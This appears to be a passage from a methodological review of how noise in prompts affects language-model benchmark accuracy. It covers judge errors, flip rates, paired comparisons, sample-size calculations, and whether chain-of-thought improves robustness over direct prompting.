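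Newer models still lost accuracy in Brittlebench, including 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 under the most harmful word-level changes. This doesn't contradict Hua and colleagues, because those changes damaged the text of the questions, which Hua and colleagues left intact. Brittlebench's paraphrasing test is more like theirs and gave more similar results, with little effect on any model except GPT-5.

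Romanou and colleagues prompted the models to give an answer letter on the multiple-choice sets. This leaves room for a marking artefact if some replies contain no readable letter and count as wrong. Accuracy is then a product:

accuracy = share of replies that are readable × accuracy among readable replies

Suppose a perturbation lowers the share of readable replies from a model from 98% to 90%, but the model is still right in 80% of the readable ones. Its measured accuracy falls by 6.4 points, from 78.4% to 72.0%, although it is no worse at choosing answers.

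This explanation is more plausible for padding than for typos. Padding probably made many of Llama 3.1 8B's replies unreadable, while a typo inside the question is less likely to change the form of the answer. The word-level losses are therefore better evidence of real errors than the padding losses. Researchers could check this by counting the unreadable replies for each perturbation or by having a judge mark the same replies again.

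Chance may also inflate the losses, because the headline figures use the worst perturbation in each group. If six perturbations had no effect, but each measured accuracy varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of the six would on average be about 1.3 points below the true accuracy. With three perturbations, the gap would be about 0.8 points. Averaging over the perturbations avoids this bias.

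### Errors made by the judge

Judges can create instability too. When Hua and colleagues replaced the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, the results for six of the seven models barely changed, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's standard deviation across templates fell from 0.020 to 0.005. If both judges marked the same replies, most of the 0.020 spread came from the Gemini judge.

Small random errors have a large effect on strict scores such as unanimity. If a model answers a question correctly on all 12 templates and the judge makes an independent error on 2% of replies, the chance of 12 correct marks is 0.98¹², or about 78%. The model would then appear to change its answer on about 22% of such questions, even though it was stable on all of them.

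The effect on accuracy depends on two error rates. Let a be the true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × f

If s and f are the same for clean and perturbed inputs, the measured loss is the true loss multiplied by (s − f). If s is 0.98 and f is 0.05, a true loss of 10 points is measured as 9.3, which is a tolerable error.

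The judge's error rates may differ between clean and perturbed inputs. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on both, but the judge accepts 98% of its right answers to clean inputs and only 97% of its right answers to perturbed ones. This difference would make the model appear to lose 0.8 points of accuracy. For comparison, chain-of-thought reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss in Brittlebench by 0.41 points.

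A comparison of direct prompting with chain-of-thought is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the judge may see a single letter from one method and a page of reasoning from the other. Persuasive reasoning might lead it to accept a wrong answer. On GPQA, Hua and colleagues told their judge to ignore explanations. It is safer to show the judge only the final answer and have people check a sample of its decisions for each method, on both clean and perturbed inputs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a method by Feng and colleagues (2026) for calibrating an imperfect judge when researchers need to certify that a failure rate is below a set limit.

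### Separating the perturbation from chance

When a model samples its answers, researchers can estimate the effect of chance by running the clean input at least twice and calculating the flip rate between those runs. If two clean runs differ on 5% of questions, and a clean run and a perturbed run differ on 7%, chance could explain most of the 7%.

However, subtracting 5% from 7% doesn't give the exact effect of the perturbation. Suppose a model answers the clean version of a question correctly 50% of the time and the perturbed version 90% of the time. Two clean runs will get different marks half the time. So will a clean run and a perturbed run, because the clean run is equally likely to be right or wrong. The subtraction gives zero, even though the perturbation raised the solve rate by 40 percentage points.

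Running the perturbed input twice as well solves this problem. Let p be a question's solve rate on the clean input and q its solve rate on the perturbed one. For right and wrong marks,

flip rate between versions − average flip rate within versions = average of (p − q)²

In the example, two perturbed runs differ 18% of the time, so the average disagreement between runs of the same version is 34%. Subtracting this from the 50% disagreement between runs of different versions leaves 16%, which is the square of the 0.4 change in solve rate. With enough questions, the result is close to zero if the perturbation changes no solve rates, however random the model is.

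Researchers can test the rest of their procedure in a similar way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true difference to find. A researcher could apply this to prompting methods by treating a second clean run as if it were perturbed. If the calculated "loss" is clearly different from zero, something is wrong with the procedure.

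Other studies have repeated runs, which shows roughly how much scores vary by chance. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt five times on questions about Scrum, a way of organising software projects. The highest and lowest accuracy differed by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and GPT-5 mini had the largest range. These differences were too small to change the ranking of the models, but the largest is about four times the 0.41-point difference in Brittlebench. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 tasks that combine several mental skills, also found that using one run instead of five would not meaningfully change its ranking.

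The standard deviation of a few overall scores is a rough estimate of random variation, because it ignores the results on individual questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of success. Estimates of the random variation based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on each question's results. Researchers should therefore publish the score for each question in each run.

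### Repeat data on current models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four related ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded on every repeat of all four prompts. The best score under this stricter rule was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

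These results show that current models still fail unpredictably on easy tasks, but the family score combines repeated runs with changes to the prompt. A model could fail a family of four prompts because it sometimes makes random mistakes or because it always fails on one of them. Comparing repeats of one prompt with the same number of single runs of related prompts would help separate these causes. The failure rates also don't represent easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed in testing.

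Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) seems to measure chance directly. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored repeated replies to 22 of the questions by hand. It found a few clear inconsistencies, including a case in which one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

The design is useful for judging what the public sees, but not as a control for a perturbation study. Chatbots can search the web, and what they find changes from day to day. In a separate trial, Full Fact found that some chatbots corrected their errors days later, often citing its fact checks. A wrong answer on Sunday and a right one on Monday may reflect a new article rather than random sampling. To isolate chance, researchers would have to repeat each question with the same model version and without access to changing sources. Twenty-two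 questions would also give a very imprecise flip rate.

### Comparing two prompting methods

Repeating runs accounts for randomness in a model's answers, but not for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In an example from Wang, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse their ranking, because each score has a standard deviation of about five questions.

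The most efficient comparison gives both methods the same questions and looks at the difference on each one. For two prompting methods, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run both methods on the clean and perturbed versions of every question, with the same model and the same perturbations.
2. For each question and method, calculate the loss, which is the clean mark minus the average perturbed mark.
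3. Subtract one method's loss from the other's on each question. Call the result d.
4. Average d over the n questions. Its standard error is s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of d, and the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

In the five-question example, method S lost no questions between level 0 and level 3, while T lost questions 4 and 5. The values of d (T's loss minus S's) are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.4 and standard deviation 0.55, which gives a standard error of 0.24 and an interval from about −0.08 to 0.88. Five questions are far too few for this formula to be accurate, but the wide interval shows how little we can conclude from them.

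Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a "free" reduction in uncertainty, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval's 164 programming problems. For two typical models, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect at the 5% level is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing while also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for accuracy, and differences in loss may be harder to detect because each one combines four marks instead of two.

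Instead of the formula, researchers can use a bootstrap. They draw n questions at random from the original n, allowing duplicates, and recalculate the average of d. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. They draw whole questions, with all their perturbed versions and repeated runs, because drawing individual answers would count ten paraphrases of one question as ten independent questions and make the interval too narrow.

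Treating related benchmark questions as independent can make the standard error much too small. Miller calculated standard errors with and without allowing for groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, it was nearly twice the naive one. Researchers should therefore sample whole passages with all their questions from DROP, and all the translations of a problem together from MGSM.

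Testing many perturbations separately also raises the risk of a false positive. If 15 perturbations have no effect and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 54%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for paired and grouped comparisons, can correct for multiple tests. When its developers applied it to a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer statistically significant.

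### How many questions are enough?

Researchers can calculate the required number of questions before running an experiment. In a simplified form of Miller's formula,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in loss to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

For the 0.41-point difference in Brittlebench, δ is 0.0041. The value of s has to come from earlier data or an assumption. An s of 0.3 would arise, for example, if one method lost a question that the other kept on 9% of questions, split about equally between the methods, and there were no differences on the rest. The result is

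n = 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0041² ≈ 42,000 questions

The table shows how the number depends on both quantities.

| Difference in loss | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 130 | 280 | 780 |
| 2 points | 780 | 1,800 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 7,100 | 20,000 |
| 0.41 points | 19,000 | 42,000 | 117,000 |

A study with 1,000 questions and an s of 0.3 can reliably detect only differences of about 2.7 points or more. If it finds no significant difference, there could still be a difference of one or two points.

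Repeating runs reduces only the part of s that comes from chance. Suppose chance accounts for half of the variance when s is 0.3. Running everything five times then reduces the required number of questions from 42,000 to about 25,000. But each run of a question requires four answers (clean and perturbed, for both methods), so the total rises from 168,000 answers to about 500,000. Even unlimited runs would still require 21,000 questions. If new questions are available, adding them usually gives more precision for the same number of answers than repeating old ones.

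Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers less random but can increase the variance between questions, so it isn't a reliable way to reduce noise. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions whose solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model always answers a question correctly if its solve rate was above one half and always incorrectly otherwise, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller therefore recommends keeping the temperature that the study is meant to investigate and averaging over repeated answers.

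The figure of 42,000 also assumes one fixed template per method. Differences between templates add uncertainty that more questions can't remove. Suppose the standard deviation of the loss across templates of the same method is 0.5 points. With one template per method, this variation alone gives the difference between methods a 95% interval of about plus or minus 1.4 points. With 12 templates per method, the interval is still plus or minus 0.4 points, nearly as large as the difference itself.

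### Cheaper estimates over many templates

The compute needed to run every template on every question grows quickly. If researchers only need a method's average loss, they can give each question a few templates drawn at random. The average remains unbiased, and the saved compute can be used to test more questions. The clean and perturbed versions of a question should use the same template, so that a difference between templates isn't mistaken for a loss.

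PromptEval, a method by Polo and colleagues (2024), goes further and estimates the whole distribution of accuracy across templates. The general idea behind this kind of estimate is to fill in the missing results with a statistical model. A simple model gives each template t an ease aₜ and each question i a difficulty bᵢ:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(aₜ − bᵢ))

If a template has an ease of 1.0 and a question has a difficulty of 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.62. Researchers estimate ease and difficulty from the template-question combinations they have run, then use those estimates to predict the rest. Each answer helps estimate both its template's ease and its question's difficulty, so the method needs far fewer answers than a complete grid.

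This simple model assumes that a template that is easier for one question is easier for all of them. It can therefore give good estimates of average accuracy and of the spread between templates, but it is poorly suited to unanimity or worst-case accuracy, which depend on which templates fail on which questions. If five templates each cause a failure on a different question, all five are equally easy overall, and the model can't identify the failures.

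Reliably measuring how difficult each question is for a model requires several real answers to that question. *Measured or Real?* (2026) ran 15 models on 2,365 science questions in 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of solved examples. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in measured difficulty that reflects lasting differences between questions. With one configuration, reliability was at most 0.65 for every model. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

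Fewer configurations may be enough for some models. If one configuration has reliability g, the standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k configurations as kg / [1 + (k − 1)g]. A model with a reliability of 0.65 would reach 0.88 with four configurations, while one with a reliability of 0.15 would need all 32 to reach 0.85. Researchers can therefore use a small trial run to estimate how many templates a study needs before running the full experiment.

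## Does chain-of-thought make answers more robust than direct prompting?

Chain-of-thought could make a model either more or less robust to noise. A model that writes out its reasoning can restate a garbled question before solving it. Given "A trian leaves at 14:40 and the journy takes 95 minutes", it may first write that a train leaves at 14:40 and travels for 95 minutes, then work from that corrected version. But a longer output also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it copies the journey time as 59 minutes, it will get the wrong arrival time, 15:39, even if its arithmetic is correct.

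A simple calculation combines the two effects. Among the questions that a model gets right on clean input,

share of answers spoiled = share of chains where noise causes a slip × share of those slips that reach the answer

Suppose noise in the question causes an error in 10% of reasoning chains, and the model fails to recover from 30% of those errors. Chain-of-thought then loses 3% of its correct answers. With direct prompting, the model has no written steps in which to notice a misreading. Direct prompting is more robust only if noise makes it lose less than 3% of its correct answers. Comparing the two methods on noisy questions measures the overall loss, while inserting errors into the reasoning measures only how often those errors lead to a wrong answer.

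### Claude Opus 4.5 under word-level noise

Romanou and colleagues compared the methods on Brittlebench's six multiple-choice benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.5 and three kinds of word-level noise: typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces between words. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracies.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Points lost | Growth in error rate |
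|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 | × 1.35 |
| Chain-of-thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 | × 1.34 |

Chain-of-thought reduced the accuracy lost to noise by only 0.41 points. It raised accuracy itself by more, 1.02 points on clean questions and 1.43 on noisy ones. The paper reports a 17% reduction in the loss, but it divides 0.41 by the loss with chain-of-thought. Relative to the loss with direct prompting, the reduction is 15%.

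Noise raised the error rate by about a third with both chain-of-thought and direct prompting. Chain-of-thought may therefore lose fewer points of accuracy only because it makes fewer errors to begin with.

Chain-of-thought reduced the loss on most of the six benchmarks, but accuracy did not improve on MathQA or TruthfulQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that Claude may already have been close to its ceiling on those two, or that reasoning helps some tasks more than others.

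In a regression on 247,612 answers, chain-of-thought reduced the accuracy lost to noise by an estimated 0.8 points (p = 0.005), about twice the raw difference. The regression allowed overall accuracy to vary between benchmarks, but assumed that chain-of-thought helps equally against noise on all of them. The low p-value is therefore weak evidence that the benefit would carry over to benchmarks beyond the six tested.

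The accuracies in this experiment are much higher than in the main Brittlebench results, where Claude scored 78.6% on clean questions. One likely reason is that Romanou and colleagues dropped a question from both methods whenever they could not extract an answer from a reply. Pooling the datasets may also contribute, because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions and GPQA has 448, so an average over all questions would mostly reflect MMLU. Dropping unreadable replies keeps formatting problems out of the comparison, but also hides any cases where noise stopped one of the methods from producing an answer.

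Romanou and colleagues then had GPT-5 rate each chain of reasoning from 0 to 100 for qualities such as coherence and completeness. Noise lowered the average rating by about two points, and each extra point was associated with 1.1 percentage points higher accuracy. Multiplying the two gives an expected accuracy loss of 2.4 percentage points, almost exactly the loss observed with chain-of-thought. This fits their explanation that reasoning protects an answer only if the noise has not damaged the reasoning too.

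However, the judge's instructions included the correct answer. The researchers removed the model's final answer from each chain and told the judge to ignore correctness, but a judge can usually infer the answer from the remaining reasoning. It may have rated some chains poorly because they led to the wrong option. The rating procedure could therefore account for part of the link between quality and accuracy.

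### Code generation

In code generation, neither method was consistently more robust. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared them on two small open models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They used 210 tasks from MHPP, a set of mostly hard Python problems, and 298 from BigCodeBench, whose tasks are closer to everyday programming. The models wrote only the program when prompted directly, but with chain-of-thought they first outlined its steps informally in pseudocode.

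The researchers varied the task description in seven ways without changing the required function's name or inputs. They measured relative degradation, also called the performance drop rate, and averaged its absolute value over models and benchmarks.

| Change | Direct prompting | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | 14.5% | 19.7% |
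| Synonyms added | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Synonyms substituted | 16.3% | 6.4–8.0% |
| Word endings changed | 10.1% | 22.1% |
| Translated and translated back | 10.3% | 6.4% |

(The paper prints the chain-of-thought figure for substituted synonyms as "8028". The range in the table follows from its rank.)

The average over all seven changes is about 13% for both methods, but the changes rank quite differently by effect. Changing word endings, for example from "returns" to "returned", had the largest effect with chain-of-thought and the second smallest with direct prompting. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct prompting depends on particular words in the description, while a chain of reasoning depends more on grammatical cues. That would explain why synonyms matter more with direct prompting and word endings matter more with chain-of-thought, but they did not test it.

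These figures are absolute values, which count improvements as well as losses, so they don't show how much harm each change did. Chance also raises the averages. With direct prompting, DeepSeek-Coder solved only 22 of the 298 BigCodeBench tasks (7.4%) on its first attempt, so gaining or losing one task gives a relative change of 4.5%. The models sampled their answers at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, so even a second run on the clean descriptions would probably have produced some "degradation".

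Liu and colleagues also tested whether degradation differed between the methods. Their effect size r runs from 0 to 1, and they count values of at least 0.5 as large.

| Model | MHPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-Coder | 0.12 | 0.85 |

All the differences except the 0.12 were statistically significant. But r has no sign, so a value of 0.85 means that one method consistently degraded more than the other, but we can't tell from r which one it was.

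The evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest. For three of the four tests, r and the p-value together imply about 42 pairs of results, which matches seven input changes at two temperatures under three scoring rules (7 × 2 × 3). The scoring rules count a task as solved if at least one of 1, 5 or 10 attempts passes. These rules overlap heavily, so the 42 pairs are not independent.

On clean descriptions, the effect of chain-of-thought also depended on the model and the task. At the lower temperature, it raised DeepSeek-Coder's first-attempt success on BigCodeBench from 7.4% to 10.4% but lowered it on MHPP from 25.2% to 21.4%. CodeLlama-13B, an older model that the researchers excluded from the robustness tests, fell from 17.1% to 8.1% on MHPP.

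Some of chain-of-thought's benefit may come from clarifying the task. When the instructions warned that the description might contain noise, Qwen-Coder's success rate on clean MHPP tasks rose from 26.2% to 32.4% with direct prompting. With chain-of-thought it rose from 27.6% to 31.0%, moving from slightly ahead of direct prompting to slightly behind. The warning also made both methods more stable on noisy descriptions, and direct prompting benefited more consistently.

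In one example, noise changed Qwen-Coder's whole plan for deciding the order in which to run jobs with given start times and durations. Given the clean description, the model planned to sort all the jobs by duration. When random letters were capitalized, it planned to simulate the passage of time and choose among the jobs available at each moment. The new plan was not necessarily worse, since the original ignored the start times.

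Liu and colleagues found little sign that models were less certain near the start of outputs that failed, as they might be if early mistakes caused most failures. The correlation between failure and uncertainty in roughly the first third of an output was below 0.2 for every model and never significant at the 5% level. This doesn't rule out early mistakes as the main cause, because a model can misread a question without being uncertain.

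### Does theory favour longer reasoning?

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, offers a mathematical argument that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of noise. It treats reasoning as a repeated calculation. After each step, the model has an internal state, represented by a list of numbers, and the next step computes a new state from the old one and the question:

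state after step k = f(state after step k − 1, question)

The state before the first step is zero, whatever the question.

The main assumption is that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a fixed limit on how much its output can change for a given change in its inputs. Suppose a perturbation moves the numerical representation of the question by a distance D. Let E(k) be the distance between the clean and noisy states after step k. The assumption then gives

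E(k) ≤ g × E(k − 1) + C × D

The constant g (gamma in the paper) limits how much of the earlier difference survives a step. The paper assumes that g is less than 1, so earlier differences shrink. The constant C limits how much new difference a step can add when the model rereads the noisy question.

Applying this inequality K times leads to the paper's main bound:

E(K) ≤ [A × g^K + C × (1 − g^K) / (1 − g)] × D

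where A is the largest possible value of E(1) / D, the difference after the first step relative to the change in the question. As K grows, g^K approaches zero and the bound approaches C × D / (1 − g).

The paper concludes that the bound falls as the number of steps increases. Rearranging the part in square brackets shows when this is true:

C / (1 − g) + g^K × [A − C / (1 − g)]

The bound falls as K grows only if A is greater than C / (1 − g), but A is at most C. Both calculations start from a state of zero, so the only difference in the first step comes from the question, and the Lipschitz assumption limits its effect to C × D. Since C is never greater than C / (1 − g), the bound can only rise with K or stay the same.

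The problem arises in the appendix's proof, which correctly derives a term equal to g^K times the difference before the first step. That difference is zero, but the proof then replaces it with the difference after the first step without adjusting the rest of the formula.

The table shows the effect for C = 1, g = 0.5 and D = 1.

| Steps | Bound without the replacement | Paper's bound, A = 1 | Paper's bound, A = 4 |
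|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| Infinitely many | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Only the numbers in the last column fall, and that column uses a value of A that the assumptions rule out. The argument could work if the clean and noisy states already differed greatly before the reasoning began, but the paper defines the starting state as zero.

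The theory gives no reason to expect that more reasoning steps will help. But a rising bound doesn't show that they are harmful, because the actual difference may be far below the bound.

The same limitation affects the paper's second conclusion, that even infinitely many steps cannot remove the effect of noise. The actual effect can be zero even when its upper limit is above zero. For example, noise would have no effect on a model that ignores the question, yet that model would satisfy the inequality for any positive C.

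According to the theory, if g is less than 1, the difference remains bounded however long the reasoning gets. If an answer stays the same whenever the final state moves by no more than R, then no perturbation smaller than R × (1 − g) / C can change the answer, regardless of the number of steps.

To check the assumption about g, the researchers treated the bound as an exact equation and fitted it to real models. All the fitted values of g were below 1. The theory treats g as fixed for a given model, but the estimates for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 on MATH, a set of competition problems, to 0.01 on GPQA. The paper doesn't report the fitted values of A and C, which would show whether the fitted curve falls or rises.

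### Do models that reason longer give more stable answers?

The paper's experiments are more favourable to longer reasoning. The researchers collected between 11 and 29 prompts per benchmark from programs that search for better prompts, and had four models each generate one answer per prompt at temperature zero. They used normalised entropy, where 0 means that all the answers match, to measure how widely the answers to each question varied.

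| Model | MATH: accuracy | MATH: entropy | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | MMLU-Pro: entropy | GPQA: accuracy | GPQA: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 0.475 | 11.2% | 0.622 | 17.5% | 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 0.366 | 41.0% | 0.350 | 26.6% | 0.467 |
| Llama-R1 8B | 64.8% | 0.158 | 44.8% | 0.292 | 28.5% | 0.371 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking mode | 77.2% | 0.097 | 46.9% | 0.162 | 37.3% | 0.214 |

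Llama-R1 and Qwen3 write long chains of reasoning, and their answers were the most stable. But Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 come from different developers and differ in training data and general ability, and any of these differences could explain the fall in entropy on MATH from 0.366 to 0.097. The experiment also compares only models that reason for different lengths. Without a direct-prompting condition, it can't show whether reasoning makes answers more stable than answering directly.

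Llama 3.1 and Llama-R1 are a better pair to compare, because DeepSeek made Llama-R1 by training Llama 3.1 on reasoning produced by its R1 model. On GPQA, Llama-R1's entropy was about 0.10 lower, although its accuracy was only two points higher. When the researchers gave every model the same prompts, the entropy difference was 0.07. Training a model to reason at length may therefore make its answers more stable even if it doesn't improve accuracy much. The training could also have had other effects, such as making the format of the answers more regular.

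Format probably affected the GPQA results. With four options and 20 prompts, normalised entropy can't exceed 0.463, but the average for Llama 3.1 was 0.467, so some of its recorded answers must not have been one of the four options. A model that follows the requested format more reliably would look more stable for that reason alone.

The researchers also counted the steps in each chain. Entropy generally fell as the number of steps rose, but one-step answers were also stable, probably because those questions were easy. Accuracy did not necessarily rise with the number of steps, since harder questions tend to require more steps. These results pool all the models and benchmarks, so the chains with many steps may come mostly from the stronger models.

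In a more controlled test, the researchers told the models to reason in exactly K steps, with K from 1 to 16. Entropy fell at first and then levelled off as the number of steps grew. The models often ignored the requested number, so the researchers plotted the results by the number of steps the models actually wrote. This brings back part of the problem, because that number depends on the model and the difficulty of the question. Plotting the results by the requested number would have kept the comparison between instructions fair.

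The paper's other theoretical result is that, for a simplified attention mechanism, the bound gets looser as the numerical representation of the input or the internal state gets longer. Across questions, the length of the input representation had a correlation of 0.51 with entropy, but the correlation for the internal state was only 0.23. The researchers then chose, for each question, the prompt with the smallest product of the two lengths. With this method, Llama 3.1's accuracy on GPQA was 32.3%, compared with 27.6% for the best competing method. Since the method uses only one prompt per question, they didn't measure whether it also made the answers more stable.

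### Errors inserted into the reasoning

Perturbing the question and perturbing the chain of reasoning test different abilities. A model given a question with a typo has to work out what the user meant. If researchers instead insert a mistake into the reasoning, the question is unchanged, and the model can return to it and recalculate. Recovering from an inserted mistake may therefore be easier than recovering from a misreading caused by noise in the question.

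In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first part of a solution to a GSM8K maths problem and asked them to finish it. They compared accuracy after a correct partial solution with accuracy after an altered one, using 100 problems for each of five kinds of alteration.

| Alteration | Average loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 18.0 | 58 (Ministral 3B) |
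| Different units | 8.6 | 33 (Ministral 3B) |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) |
| Unnecessary information | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) |

Wrong calculations mostly affected the small models. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 95% to 39%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99% to 92%, and the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not fall. In one problem, the altered solution included 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. In another, the solution included 40 − 7 = 89, and Gemini 3 Flash explicitly corrected the result to 33.

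The other rows need more caution. The unit changes, such as giving a time in seconds instead of minutes, were mathematically correct, and some problems didn't specify the unit for the answer, so some replies marked wrong may have been right in another unit. The solutions with unnecessary information sometimes already contained the final answer. One, for a problem about Rachel's age, stated several times that she was 19, which was the answer. A small loss on such problems is weak evidence that models can filter out distractions.

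Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that errors inserted into a model's reasoning led to wrong final answers more often on harder tasks. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They tested this on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

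| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On easy questions, Gemma usually reached the right answer despite the error in its written steps, because those steps had little influence on the answer. On hard questions, it followed the steps more closely, including the wrong ones.

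GSM8K was the only benchmark with altered numbers in the main experiment, so Jia and Mu also tested both kinds of error on easy and hard tasks. Altered numbers spoiled 3.9% of Gemma's answers on GSM8K and 64.5% on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. False statements in words spoiled 6.5% and 18.6%, respectively. Both kinds of error spoiled more answers on the harder task. Altered numbers spoiled far more than false statements on multistep arithmetic, probably because a wrong number directly affects the calculation.

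The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that errors had spread in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the order of difficulty stayed the same but the differences between the benchmarks were smaller.

Jia and Mu's results partly support the concern about early errors. Across all the benchmarks, Gemma's final answer was wrong 33.5% of the time after an error a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% after one in the middle and 22.5% after one at three quarters. Errors were also more likely to spread when more steps followed them.

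The two studies give different results for the same model and benchmark. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's test, Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points on GSM8K after a wrong calculation, but in Jia and Mu's test, only 12.4% of its answers became wrong. Jia and Mu used only problems that the model had already solved, and altered the model's own reasoning. Aravindan and Kejriwal used solutions from the dataset, which the model might not have been able to produce. A model may also be more likely to rely on a partial solution from a user than on its own.

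Neither study measures how often a typo in a question causes an error in the reasoning. If typos caused errors in 1% of chains, and 40% of those errors carried through to the answer, typos would make 0.4% of answers wrong. Researchers could estimate both rates by running chain-of-thought prompting on questions with typos, marking the first wrong step in each chain and recording whether the model recovered.

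### Models that reason by default

Comparing chain-of-thought with direct prompting is harder when a model reasons with either prompt. Liu and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, out of their comparison because it produced a chain of thought even when the prompt asked only for code. They still included it in their analysis of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues did compare the templates on two other OpenAI models, using clean task descriptions. Asking for pseudocode first lowered GPT-5 mini's first-attempt success rate on MHPP from 55.2% to 49.0%, and GPT-5 nano's from 21.9% to 17.6%. They suggest that the models already plan internally, so a written plan only adds opportunities for error. If so, the experiment compares one round of reasoning with two, and can't show how the models would perform without any reasoning.

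The DeepSeek model in Jia and Mu's study raises a similar problem. It spread errors least often on two of the three benchmarks, although it was less accurate than Gemma on all three. Jia and Mu attribute the low error-spreading rate to training that encourages the model to check its work. But they altered the explanation the model writes after its main reasoning, so if that reasoning was still available, the model could have recovered the right answer from it without noticing the error.

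In Golsefid's study, noisy questions did no measurable harm to o4-mini, which has built-in reasoning. But the study didn't test a version of o4-mini without reasoning, so the result could be due to the model's general ability.

A fair test would vary the template and the built-in reasoning separately on the same model. Qwen3 8B is suitable because users can turn its thinking mode on or off.

| Template | Thinking off | Thinking on |
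|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer only | Direct prompting | Built-in reasoning |
| Asks for written steps | Chain-of-thought | Both kinds of reasoning |

If all four conditions use the same questions and perturbations, comparing the two rows with thinking off would show the effect of chain-of-thought prompting, and comparing the two columns in the first row would show the effect of built-in reasoning. Researchers would also need to check that the model doesn't write out its reasoning when the template asks only for the answer.

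Some models don't let users turn reasoning off completely, but researchers can still compare different amounts of it. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5's response to noise only at the minimal reasoning setting. Repeating that test at higher settings would show whether more reasoning reduces the loss from noise, although it would still lack a condition with no reasoning.

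## How do few-shot examples, voting and input correction compare?

Chain-of-thought adds reasoning to the model's output. Few-shot examples and input correction change the model's input, and voting combines several of its answers. These three methods address different causes of instability and require different amounts of computation.

| Method | What it adds | Model calls per question | Problem it could reduce |
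|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | Solved examples before the question | 1, with a longer prompt | Uncertainty about the task or the answer format |
| Voting over samples | Several answers to the same prompt | One per vote | Chance |
| Voting over templates | Answers to several templates | One per vote | Effects of wording and layout |
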